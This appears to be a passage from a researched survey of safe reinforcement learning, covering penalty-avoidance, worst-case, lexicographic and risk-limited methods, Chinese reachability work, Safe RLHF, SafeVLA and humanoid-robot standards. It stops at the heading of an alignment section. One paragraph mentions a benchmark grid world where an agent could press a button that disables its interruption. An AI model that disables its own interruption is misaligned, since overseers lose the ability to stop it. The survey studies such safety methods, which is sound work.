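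Their test was Keepaway, a standard task in which one team of simulated players tries to keep the ball from another. *A New Improved Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm for Keepaway* (Watanabe, Miyazaki and Kobayashi, 2009) had used it for a different problem. The algorithm needs a finite list of situations, but positions on a pitch vary continuously. An earlier method built that list during learning, which could produce unsuitable categories when several players' actions were not synchronized. This paper replaced that method with uniform categories whose size the learner estimates beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning for Penalty Avoidance in Continuous State Spaces* (Miyazaki and Kobayashi, 2007) applied the earlier method to balancing a pole on a cart. *Proposal of the Continuous-Valued Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm* (Miyazaki, 2012) extended the approach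 to continuous actions and a two-legged LEGO robot.

Improved PARP also needs many trials to find the penalty rules, because it saves memory by forgetting each episode's transitions. The Expected Failure Probability Algorithm is meant to need fewer. It propagates an estimate of the probability of failure from rule to rule. Miyazaki, Muraoka and Kobayashi (2013) introduced it in a conference paper, *Proposal of a propagation algorithm of the Expected Failure Probability*, and Muraoka, Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2016) published the journal version. Both papers also consider several agents that learn at once. This is harder because an action that failed when a teammate was untrained may be safe once the teammate has improved, and the old estimate is then wrong. Miyazaki, Furukawa and Kobayashi, in *Proposal of PSwithEFP and its Evaluation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later used the estimated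 probability directly to choose actions and tested the method on Keepaway.

The Japanese work at first banned anything that could fail, and later estimated the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki had built their method around that probability by 2005. Neither group seems to have drawn on the other. Geibel and Wysotzki's review of related work doesn't mention Miyazaki, and the 2009 soccer study cites none of the European work described below.

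### Heger's worst case

The European researchers did know one another's work. In the earliest of the three proposals, Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the expected value itself, calling it a potentially treacherous basis for decisions. His alternative judges each policy by the worst total that could follow. His learning rule, Q̂-learning ("Q-hat"), looks like Q-learning without the averaging. In terms of reward, it is

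Q(s,a) ← min[ Q(s,a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The estimate can only fall. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, describes it as a memory of the worst sample so far.

Suppose the penalty for a crash is 5, and the estimates for both routes start at 10. One trip on each route lowers them to 1 for the safe route and 2 for the risky one. The first crash lowers the risky route's estimate to 2 − 5 = −3, and no number of good trips would raise it again. From then on the cart takes the safe route. Any penalty above 1 is enough to cause this, whatever the probability of a crash, whereas a learner that averages would need a penalty above 20. The designer still has to choose a penalty, but a very rough estimate is enough.

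The starting value matters because the estimates can't rise. If both started at 0, they would stay at 0 however many trips succeeded, and the learner could never tell that one route gave more reward than the other. The proof that the method finds the best worst case therefore requires estimates that start at or above the true values. A faulty sensor is a bigger problem in practice, because one false report of a crash lowers an estimate permanently.

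The method also fails to distinguish between options when every option could fail. In an example from Geibel and Wysotzki, the squares along two edges of a 6 by 6 grid are fatal, and every move has a 21 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. From any ordinary square, an unlucky sequence of moves can end at a fatal edge. All policies therefore have the same worst outcome, and the criterion does not favour moving away from the edge.

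A learner that judges each route by its worst case can even favour the more dangerous one. Suppose again that the cart crashes once in a thousand trips on the safe route. After one crash on each route, the estimates are 1 − 5 = −4 for the safe route and 2 − 5 = −3 for the risky one. The risky route has the better worst case because the cart earns more there before it crashes, so the learner will take that route and crash 50 times as often.

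Heger foresaw part of this difficulty. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a variant of his in which the learner ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level α. With α at 0.01, the learner ignores the rare crash on the safe route but not the common one on the risky route. This threshold serves much the same purpose as the Japanese cutting parameter. Mihatsch and Neuneier, who worked on a related method, likewise conclude in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that considering only the worst case is typically too restrictive.

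### Criteria in order

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, a 1998 paper by Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, a group in Budapest, starts from a version of an old story in which a hungry donkey stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other. It can't bear to lose either, so it stays in the middle and starves.

They kept two separate totals, food eaten and plates stolen, and ranked the first above the second. The donkey must first eat enough to stay alive. Among the policies that achieve this, it chooses the one that loses the fewest plates. They capped the food total at the amount needed for survival, which makes it a satisficing criterion. Without the cap, the donkey would always prefer a policy with one more mouthful, and the thefts would matter only when two policies provided exactly the same amount of food.

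The same scheme works for the cart if safety comes first and reward second. Safety here is the probability of a trip without a crash, which is 100 per cent on the safe route and 95 per cent on the risky one. If the threshold is 99 per cent, only the safe route qualifies, however much reward the risky one offers. If the threshold is 90 per cent, both routes qualify, and the cart takes the one with the higher reward.

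The usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply to ranked totals, so Gabor and colleagues proved convergence one criterion at a time. The estimates for the first criterion converge as usual. Since there are only finitely many actions, the set of actions that are best by that criterion eventually stops changing. The estimates for the second criterion then converge within that fixed set, and the same argument applies to each later criterion.

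They also found that Heger's rule can fail here. Early in learning, the set of best actions may be wrong, which can push a second-criterion estimate below its true value. Because the estimate can never rise, it stays too low. They therefore used a method that learns a model of the possible transitions and recalculates the values from it.

They tested that method on noughts and crosses, with avoiding defeat as the first criterion and finishing quickly as the second. They checked every ending that the trained player could still reach. It avoided defeat in 96 to 100 per cent of those endings against opponents that made at least some random moves, and in 85 per cent against a perfect opponent. A player with only the first criterion avoided defeat in 73 to 76 per cent.

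The player with ranked criteria did better because it explored more, not because ranking is a better way to learn. Its second criterion happened to make untried moves look attractive. When Gabor and colleagues gave the single-criterion player an ordinary exploration method, it did about as well. Exploration also led to more lost games during training, a drawback they acknowledged.

Later papers disagree about how well established the theory is. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a family of algorithms and proves that they converge to policies that are optimal for the ranked objectives. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. They also report that some of these methods never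 reach the goal.

The cap causes trouble because the right action now depends on how much the donkey has already eaten, while an ordinary policy depends only on the present state. A donkey that has eaten enough should guard the plates, and one that hasn't should eat, even if both are standing in the same spot. Gabor and colleagues replaced the capped total with an approximation that never overstates the food eaten. Any policy that passes their test therefore keeps the donkey alive, but the policy that would have saved the most plates may fail it.

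### A limit on the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki, in Osnabrück and Berlin, asked the designer to set a limit ω on the probability of failure. Some states, such as an overflowing tank, are *error states*, and an episode ends when the system enters one. The *risk* ρ of a policy from a given state is the probability that it ever leads to an error state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value V among those whose risk is at most ω.

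This is a constrained Markov decision process, as in the first section, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for entering an error state. An episode incurs this cost at most once, so the expected total equals the probability of failure.

The algorithm then combines the two with a weight ξ and looks for the policy that maximises

ξV − ρ

The algorithm begins with ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and learns the safest policy it can. If even that policy's risk exceeds the limit ω, the designer knows the limit can't be met. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in steps, giving more weight to reward, until the risk exceeds ω. It then uses the best policy it found below the limit.

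For the cart, the safe route scores ξ and the risky one 2ξ − 0.05, so the risky route wins once ξ is above 0.05. Dividing both scores by ξ gives 1 and 2 − 0.05/ξ. A weight of ξ is therefore equivalent to a crash penalty of 1/ξ, and 0.05 corresponds to the penalty of 20 from the start of this section. Geibel and Wysotzki point out this equivalence, which holds when reward and risk have the same discount factor. Their algorithm is thus searching for the right negative reward, but the designer no longer has to set it. The designer states a tolerable crash probability, and the algorithm finds the matching penalty and finds a new one if the rewards change.

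With ω = 0.04, the cart always takes the safe route and earns 1. Randomising, as the coin-tossing cart in the first section does, could raise this to 1.8. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only policies without randomness, partly to keep the machine's behaviour predictable.

In their grid world, the reward was 1 for reaching either of two goals, one of which lay next to the fatal edges. The limit on risk was 13 per cent. The safest policy kept all 25 non-fatal squares within the limit and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value, 0.46, broke the limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept every non-fatal square within the limit. Staying within the limit therefore reduced the value by at most 4 per cent, but only because the task offered a second goal away from the edges.

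A more realistic test came from chemical engineering. A tank receives an irregular inflow and feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow is steady at 0.8. Over 16 steps, the controller has to keep the outflow near 0.8 without letting the tank get too full or too empty. The table shows the total squared deviation from 0.8 for the learned controllers and for an analytical method by Li and colleagues, so lower is better.

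| Method | At most 20% risk | At most 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner that sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.020 |
| Learner that doesn't | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The first learner did best, but it had an advantage over the analytical method, which fixes all its actions in advance without using observations of the tank. The second learner, which lacked that advantage, did better than the analytical method at one limit and worse at the other. The main benefit of learning was that it didn't need the inflow to follow a bell curve or the equations to be linear. In a harder version that also limited chemical concentrations, the lowest risk the algorithm reached was 6.2 per cent. A designer who insisted on 5 per cent would have had to improve the plant or its sensors.

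The tank also shows why risk in this sense differs from variability. Mihatsch and Neuneier's method has a setting that makes a learner more or less averse to bad returns. Geibel and Wysotzki tried it on the tank, and the setting had no useful effect. A controller that always pumps at exactly 0.8 gets a perfect return every time, so its return never varies, even though the tank overflows or runs dry. Making the learner more averse to bad returns can't prevent these failures because the return doesn't include them.

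Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that they can estimate the risk of a finished policy by testing it, but with neural networks they can't guarantee anything beforehand. Even in small problems, the algorithm may switch back and forth between policies if it discounts reward but not risk. Discounting both prevents this but understates the danger. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as a risk of only 12 per cent. They suggest learning with the discounted risk, then checking that the undiscounted risk stays within the limit.

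### When no option is completely safe

The methods differ most when every useful option carries some risk. Suppose the cart can take the safe route, where it now crashes on 0.1 per cent of trips; take the risky route, where it crashes on 5 per cent; or stay in the garage and earn nothing.

| Method | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding everything up | crash price 10 | risky route |
| | crash price 100 | safe route |
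| | crash price 1,000,000 | garage |
| Worst case | crash price above 2 | garage |
| Ranked criteria, safety first | no cap | garage |
| | 99% is safe enough | safe route |
| Limit on risk | 1% | safe route |
| | 0.05% | garage |
| Improved PARP | cutting parameter 0.01 | safe route |

With a cutting parameter of 0, PARP would ban both routes after one crash on each. It would also reject staying in the garage as irrational, because that never earns a reward, so the learner would have to fall back on the lowest penalty level. PARP is the only one of these methods that treats doing nothing as a failure in its own right, though the soccer robots' penalty for running out of time had the same purpose.

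All the settings that lead to the safe route involve a tolerance or a moderate penalty, so designers using these methods must still choose a number. A tolerance is the better kind of number to choose. A penalty of 100 has no meaning until all the other rewards are fixed, but people can discuss whether a 1 per cent chance of a crash is acceptable without knowing what a delivery earns, and they can compare their answer with accident records.

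The Japanese and German methods apply their tolerances differently. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit covers a whole episode, while the cutting parameter applies to one rule at a time. If a trip involves 20 choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, all of them pass a cutting parameter of 0.01, but the chance of failure on the whole trip is 18 per cent.

None of the methods protects the cart while it is learning. PARP and Heger's rule can detect a danger only after an accident, though one accident is enough. A method that estimates probabilities needs many more. To measure a 5 per cent risk with a typical error of half a percentage point, the cart has to make about 1,900 trips and crash about 95 times. The search for ξ also crosses the limit by design, in order to locate it. The methods therefore suit simulators, games, and physical systems where a failure does little damage. The safety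 filters and backup policies of an earlier section offer more protection during learning, but they need a model or a known safe policy.

Setting a separate limit for each harm would address the soccer robots' problem, where the most common failure crowded out the others. A designer could allow a scraped bumper on 5 per cent of trips and an injury on one trip in a million. But measuring a one-in-a-million risk to within 10 per cent takes about a hundred million trips, which would include about a hundred injuries.

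## What safety methods has Chinese work on robots and driving produced?

Researchers can't measure a one-in-a-million risk by letting real robots injure people, so they have to simulate the accidents. Groups at Tsinghua and Peking universities train neural networks in simulators, either to learn where recovery becomes impossible or to track harm separately from reward. An older Chinese line of work, closer to control theory, required only that every policy the learner tries keep the system stable.

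### Admissible policies

The older line of research comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Lei Guo had studied the limits of feedback. His theorem with Xie implies that a controller needs some prior knowledge of a system that can change steeply. Derong Liu and Qinglai Wei, at the Academy's Institute of Automation, supplied prior knowledge in the form of a controller that already works. Their method, *adaptive dynamic programming*, solves the Bellman equation approximately, using one neural network to estimate the cost-to-go and another to choose the actions. The method owes more to American research than to Guo's. *Analysis of extremum value theorems for function spaces in optimal control* (2017) describes their convergence proof as similar to an earlier one by Al-Tamimi and colleagues, who worked in Texas.

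Liu and Wei's learner alternates between computing the future cost of its current policy from each state and switching to the actions that minimise the next step's cost plus that future cost. Its initial policy must be *admissible*, which *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design* (2013) defines as making the system stable and keeping the total cost finite.

Suppose a cart's distance x from its centre line doubles at each step unless it steers, so that x′ = 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The policy u = −kx multiplies the distance by 2 − k, so it is admissible, meaning that it brings the cart back to the centre line, only if k lies between 1 and 3. If the learner starts at k = 1.1, its cost-to-go is 11.6x². The policy that minimises the cost of the current step plus this cost-to-go from the next position has k = 1.84. Two more rounds give 1.64 and then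 1.62, which is the optimum to two decimal places. Each new policy is also admissible, because the previous policy's cost-to-go keeps falling under it and so serves as a Lyapunov function.

If the learner starts at k = 0, the cart's error grows without limit and the true cost is infinite. But the equation for the cost-to-go Px² becomes P = 1 + 4P, which still has a solution, P = −1/3. A learner that used this value would next choose k = −1, which triples the error at every step.

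The learner therefore needs a stabilising controller from the start, for a plant that nobody fully understands. Value iteration, a related method, avoids this requirement by starting from a cost estimate of zero. In the example, its first four policies are k = 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.6. The first lets the error double and the second only holds it constant, so an engineer would want to run those rounds on a computer and not on the cart. *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Meng, Wang and Zhao, 2025) proposes a version of Liu and Wei's kind of learner that doesn't need a stabilising policy at the start.

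Liu and Wei's applications were industrial. The reference list of *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes their work on controlling the temperature of the water-gas shift reaction, a step in making hydrogen. It also includes American work on stabilising an Apache helicopter.

An admissible policy can still be dangerous, because stability concerns where the system ends up, and a car also has to avoid obstacles on the way there. With k = 2.9, the cart swings from side to side of its line, and each swing is 10 per cent smaller than the last. If it starts a metre to the right of the line and there is a wall half a metre to the left, it hits the wall on the first swing.

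### The worst violation still to come

Shengbo Eben Li's group, at Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility, works on this second problem. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) call states *safe* if they are merely allowed and *feasible* if they are recoverable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses the same two terms. The largest feasible region is the same set as the viability kernel, and the group added a way to learn it together with a policy that also earns reward.

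Let h(s) be positive when state s breaks the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. (This is the opposite sign from the h of the safety filters.) The *safety value* V(s) of a policy is the largest h that the system will ever reach if it follows the policy from s. It satisfies a short recursion:

V(s) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. In words, the worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst from the next state on. The policy's feasible region is every state with V ≤ 0.

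The simplified car from the discussion of viability kernels shows how this works. In each step, it slows by 1 and then moves. It starts five cells from a wall at speed 4, one cell too close to stop. Here h is minus the gap between the car and the wall, and a negative gap means the car is inside the wall.

| Step | Speed | Gap | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
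| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The recursion carries the 1 in the last row back to the first row, three steps before the crash. If the gap were six cells, every V would be 0 and the start would be feasible.

Most of this comes from California. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had already linked such calculations to reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues credit the recursion for the safest possible policy to a 2019 paper by Jaime Fisac and others. A policy that always takes the safest action is of little use because it would brake even on an empty road. Yu and colleagues extended the recursion to any policy, so that a learner can pursue reward and use V only as a constraint.

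To make the learning converge, they use a discounted form:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }

Discounting can make a state look safe when a crash is already certain. With γ = 0.9, the first state of the car that is bound to crash has a value of 0.05, just high enough to be classified as unsafe. With γ = 0.8, the value is −0.81, so the learner would classify the state as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, so designers have to keep γ close to 1, which slows learning.

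### What an average leaves out

The usual constrained Markov decision process limits expected cost. Yu and colleagues object that this averages a momentary danger over the whole trip, when a driver must keep a safe distance at every moment.

Suppose a car can start from 100 equally likely states, each crash has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. If a crash is unavoidable from one of those states, the average cost is at least 0.01. That is within the limit, so training does not identify the state. The policy may also crash from four states where it could have avoided crashing, if that earns more reward. If crashes are unavoidable from ten states, no policy can get the average below 0.1, so the penalty multiplier keeps rising and the car gives up reward everywhere because of crashes it cannot prevent.

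Yu and colleagues use a separate multiplier on the safety constraint for each state. Where a violation can no longer be avoided, the multiplier rises to a very high cap, so training ignores reward and only works to reduce the violation. In other states, the multiplier stays below the cap.

They first tested the method on a moving point with limited acceleration, and the learned region closely matched the exact numerical solution. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its altitude limits. Over five runs, the quadrotor learned to follow the circle as far as the limits allowed without breaking them. A learner with a barrier function also stayed within the limits, but only by flying horizontally. Learners with an average-cost limit or a fixed penalty followed the circle more closely but broke the limits.

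These results are for fully trained policies. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method concerns safety after training converges, and that it causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the region.

### Improving the policy and the region together

In 2023 the group published a procedure with stronger proofs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a step to the two that Liu and Wei's learner alternates between:

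1. The learner computes the reward its present policy will earn from each state.
2. It computes the policy's feasible region.
3. It changes the policy. Inside the region, it picks the most rewarding action among those that stay inside. Outside, it picks the action that does most to delay or avoid a violation.

The new policy never leaves the old region once inside it, so the region can't shrink. It can grow because the new policy can enter it from some states outside. Yang and colleagues prove that the region approaches the largest possible one at a geometric rate, and that the policy's value never decreases within the existing region. The initial policy doesn't have to be admissible, and its region can be small or even empty. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and exact tables of values.

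They represent the feasible region with γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, so the value is zero if no violation ever occurs. A neural network can't reliably output an exact zero, so they treat any value below 0.1 as feasible. With their γ of 0.99, a state counts as feasible if the crash is at least 230 steps away. This is harmless if, as they assume, a car that can avoid a crash for 230 steps can avoid one forever. The assumption would be a bad one for a slowly draining battery, which could last 230 steps and still run out.

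They also show that ordinary constrained learning loses those states because it averages the cost and uses a positive limit, not because it adds costs up. A cumulative cost marks exactly the same region if the learner checks it in every state with a limit of zero.

The table gives the percentage of test runs with a violation in four simulated control tasks. All runs started from states where a safe policy exists. SAC and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and constrained policy optimisation is an American method that imposes the limit at each update.

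| Method | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a barrier function | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Optimal control, constraints ignored | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

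On a return scale where a random policy scores 0 per cent and an optimal controller that respects the constraints scores 100, feasible policy iteration scored 99, 75, 90 and 97 per cent. The percentages in the table come from only 15 to 24 starting points per task, with three training runs each, so a zero means no violation in roughly 45 to 72 trials. The researchers also designed the barrier functions by hand, and better ones might have performed better. On harder navigation tasks, violations were near zero but not zero.

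Yang and colleagues also used four small grid worlds from a benchmark by DeepMind researchers. One has a button that disables an interruption, and the benchmark was meant to check that an agent leaves the button alone. In the Tsinghua version, the agent is instead supposed to press the button before going to the goal. The learner did so without violations, because the proof applies to whatever constraint the designer writes down.

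*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later tutorial, shows the learned region growing in an emergency-braking task. The car can brake at 10 m/s², so at 10 m/s it needs 5 metres to stop. After 10 rounds of training, many fast cars crash from positions where they could have stopped. After 10,000 rounds, the learned region nearly fills the true one. The tutorial also tests hand-made rules of the form "keep a gap of at least kv²". The rule is exact with k = 0.05, but with k = 0.5 it requires a gap of 50 metres at 10 m/s, when 5 are enough.

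But a region that includes every safe state leaves no margin for error. Under the reachability constraint, the car may keep its speed until the last moment at which full braking can still prevent a crash, whereas a barrier function makes it slow down earlier, which would help on a wet road. The learned region can be only as accurate as the simulator that produced the crashes, and all the experiments described here took place in simulation. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of car chips, and Toyota's joint research centre at Tsinghua supported the 2022 work. Their support shows commercial interest, but not that the method is used on the road.

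### Two accounts for a language model

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University kept the average-cost limit and applied it to much larger systems. The group started by building tools. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provided a common set of tests for safe learners, and *OmniSafe* (2023) collected the algorithms in one library. *OmniSafe* compared its versions of standard algorithms with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, to help ensure that a poor result would reflect the method and not a programming error. Several of the same researchers then began working on chatbots.

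Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chatbot learns to score well with that network. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a person asked for one overall choice has to weigh the two privately.

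Dai and colleagues had annotators mark each reply as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another on 69 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of the safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

One network, the reward model R, learned the helpfulness rankings. Another, the cost model C, learned both the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe marks, so its zero point has a meaning: a positive cost predicts that people would call the reply harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted C ≤ 0 for every reply. They found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and settled for an average:

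maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. The chatbot trains on R minus λ times C. The multiplier λ adjusts during training, like the penalty in the first section.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from Stanford, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, they attacked the current model and added the successful attacks to its training questions. On the evaluation questions, the share of replies that people marked as harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its gains on the usual Elo scale mean a judge would prefer it to the original about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

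The original model is easy to beat, so the comparisons with other training methods are more informative. Training on one overall preference per pair made the chatbot notably more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one aim to the other, and GPT-4 judged even the models trained with values of 1 and 2 to be worse than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier.

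Limiting the average cost gives weaker protection in Safe RLHF than it did for the cart. A fall has a cost of 1 and a safe trip has a cost of 0, so safe trips can't cancel a fall. In Safe RLHF, a harmless reply has a negative cost. Leaving d aside, three replies at −1 offset one at +3, so a chatbot could give a harmful answer and stay within the limit if its other replies were harmless enough. The limit also applies to harm as the cost model estimates it, and in the researchers' own test the combined cost model classified only about 86 per cent of replies correctly.

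*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to the method. One, HC-RLHF, replaces the average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The other constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original method to models that read images.

### From chatbots to household robots

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" and outputs a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Peking group's approach to one, and presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes and looked for five kinds of trouble:

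- getting stuck in narrow corners;
- hitting obstacles the robot had seen but could no longer see;
- damaging fragile objects near the target;
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

The robot's model first learns to imitate demonstrations, then trains with constrained reinforcement learning. Each violation counts as 1, and an adjustable multiplier sets how heavily violations weigh against task success. The main comparison is with FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model for task success alone. A variant of FLaRe subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The table shows the success rate and the average number of violations per attempt.

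| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.9 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 |
| Pick it up | 92.8%, 0.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 |
| Find it and pick it up | 63.7%, 8.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

The paper reports an 83.58 per cent reduction in violations, which matches the totals over the three tasks. The hardest task accounts for most of the violations, but the reduction is more than 80 per cent in every task. The success rate rose by about three percentage points on average.

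Still, a robot that breaks a rule eight times while fetching one object isn't ready for a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent of the violations that FLaRe settled at, so a robot can meet it without being ready. This is a common choice and avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes the tolerance depend on how often the unconstrained robot broke the rules. If FLaRe had settled at twice as many violations, the constrained robot would have been allowed twice as many too.

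Some other tests are more encouraging. When the researchers gave the robots tasks that none of them could complete, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 14.6 for the imitation-trained model and 71.7 for FLaRe. The other robots kept bumping into things, while the constrained robot often stopped after a limited search, which is useful in a machine that will often fail.

The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When the robot trained in simplified one-room scenes without the five hazards, the same constrained method left 5.0 violations per search instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5 per cent. New colours alone raised violations from 0.4 to 1.8 in the pick-up task and from under 9 to 15 in the hardest task, so Zhang and colleagues seem generous in describing the safety gains as stable when the surroundings change. They also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot,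 which avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they report no success or violation rates for it.

*VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for treating safety only as a soft objective in training. It adds a layer of explicit constraints that are enforced while the robot is acting, much like the safety filters described in an earlier section. Training is also a concern because, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, a robot's unsafe experiments have physical consequences that a chatbot's don't. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the robot inside a learned video model that predicts collisions.

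*ShieldVLA* (2026), a successor to SafeVLA, applies to robots an idea that Li's group had pursued for cars. It learns an approximate feasible region from camera images. Inside that region the robot pursues reward, and near unsafe states it concentrates on recovery. An image-reading model scores how dangerous each scene looks, so people don't have to label costs by hand. Compared with SafeVLA, the method cut violations by an average of 57 per cent across five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 0.13. These results fit Yu and colleagues' argument against averages, but the two methods also get their cost signals from different sources, which may explain some of the improvement.

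### A Chinese school with American parts

Nearly every component described so far has a foreign origin. *Invariantly Admissible Policy Iteration for a Class of Nonlinear Optimal Control Problems* (2014) credits the idea of an admissible policy to Beard and colleagues, who were American. An early trial of Safe RLHF in *BeaverTails* (2023), the Peking group's collection of human judgements, used the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) credits the multiplier update to a 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues at OpenAI. SafeVLA runs in a simulator from the Allen Institute in Seattle.

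The research communities also overlap. One of the two lead authors of the 2022 Tsinghua paper had moved to Harvard by the time it appeared, and the feasibility tutorial has co-authors at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Other researchers also build directly on the Tsinghua work. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats Yu and colleagues' formulation as part of the general literature, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) starts from it.

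The Chinese work looks more like a strong regional school within an international field than a separate tradition like Yakubovich's in Leningrad or exploitation-oriented learning, where researchers had their own aims, vocabulary and journals. Its own contributions are a safety recursion for any policy, a proof that policy and region can improve together, separate human labels for help and harm, and constrained training for robots that follow language. Its emphasis on vehicles and robots may also be distinctive, although American and European groups work on those too.

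### What Chinese humanoid robots use

The potential market for these methods is large. The industry ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July 2026, over half the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In June, the government launched a programme to deploy robots regularly in representative settings by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units.

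It is uncertain how widely companies use constrained learning, because official figures like these cover the number of robots but not how their controllers learned. The research papers suggest that it is not yet the norm. Zhang and colleagues write that developers of vision-language-action models typically rely on imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, without explicit safety constraints. Unitree, a leading maker of legged robots in Hangzhou, has published code for training robots to walk. It follows the usual international method, in which the robot practises in a simulator and the reward includes penalties for such things as joints close to their limits. This approach, called reward shaping, did worse than an adjustable multiplier in both Peking studies. It may be good enough for walking, because a fall in simulation does no damage and engineers can put fixed limits on the real robot's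 motors.

Standards are beginning to cover learned control. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October that China's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes as the country's first. They take effect on 1 April 2027 and cover general requirements, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, manipulation, and simulation test platforms. They are recommended standards, so companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

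Neither report mentions a requirement that a learned controller come with a stability proof, a computed feasible region or a limit on violations. The standard on simulation platforms could still matter a good deal. SafeVLA's robot became much less safe when its training scenes contained no hazards, and a test in hazard-free scenes would probably have missed the problem.

The ministry's draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and is open for comment until 23 September 2026. Xinhua reports that the standards' subjects include capability testing, safety governance, and ethical and social-impact assessment.

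## Did alignment researchers overlook these ideas, and would the ideas help them?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, especially systems capable enough to do great damage if they don't. Like many of the engineers in the earlier sections, alignment researchers worry about learners that cause harm while pursuing a goal. If alignment researchers overlooked the older work, it should be missing from their reference lists.

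*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, divides the accidents that machine-learning systems might cause into five research problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe describe this classification as commonly cited.

### What the reference lists contain

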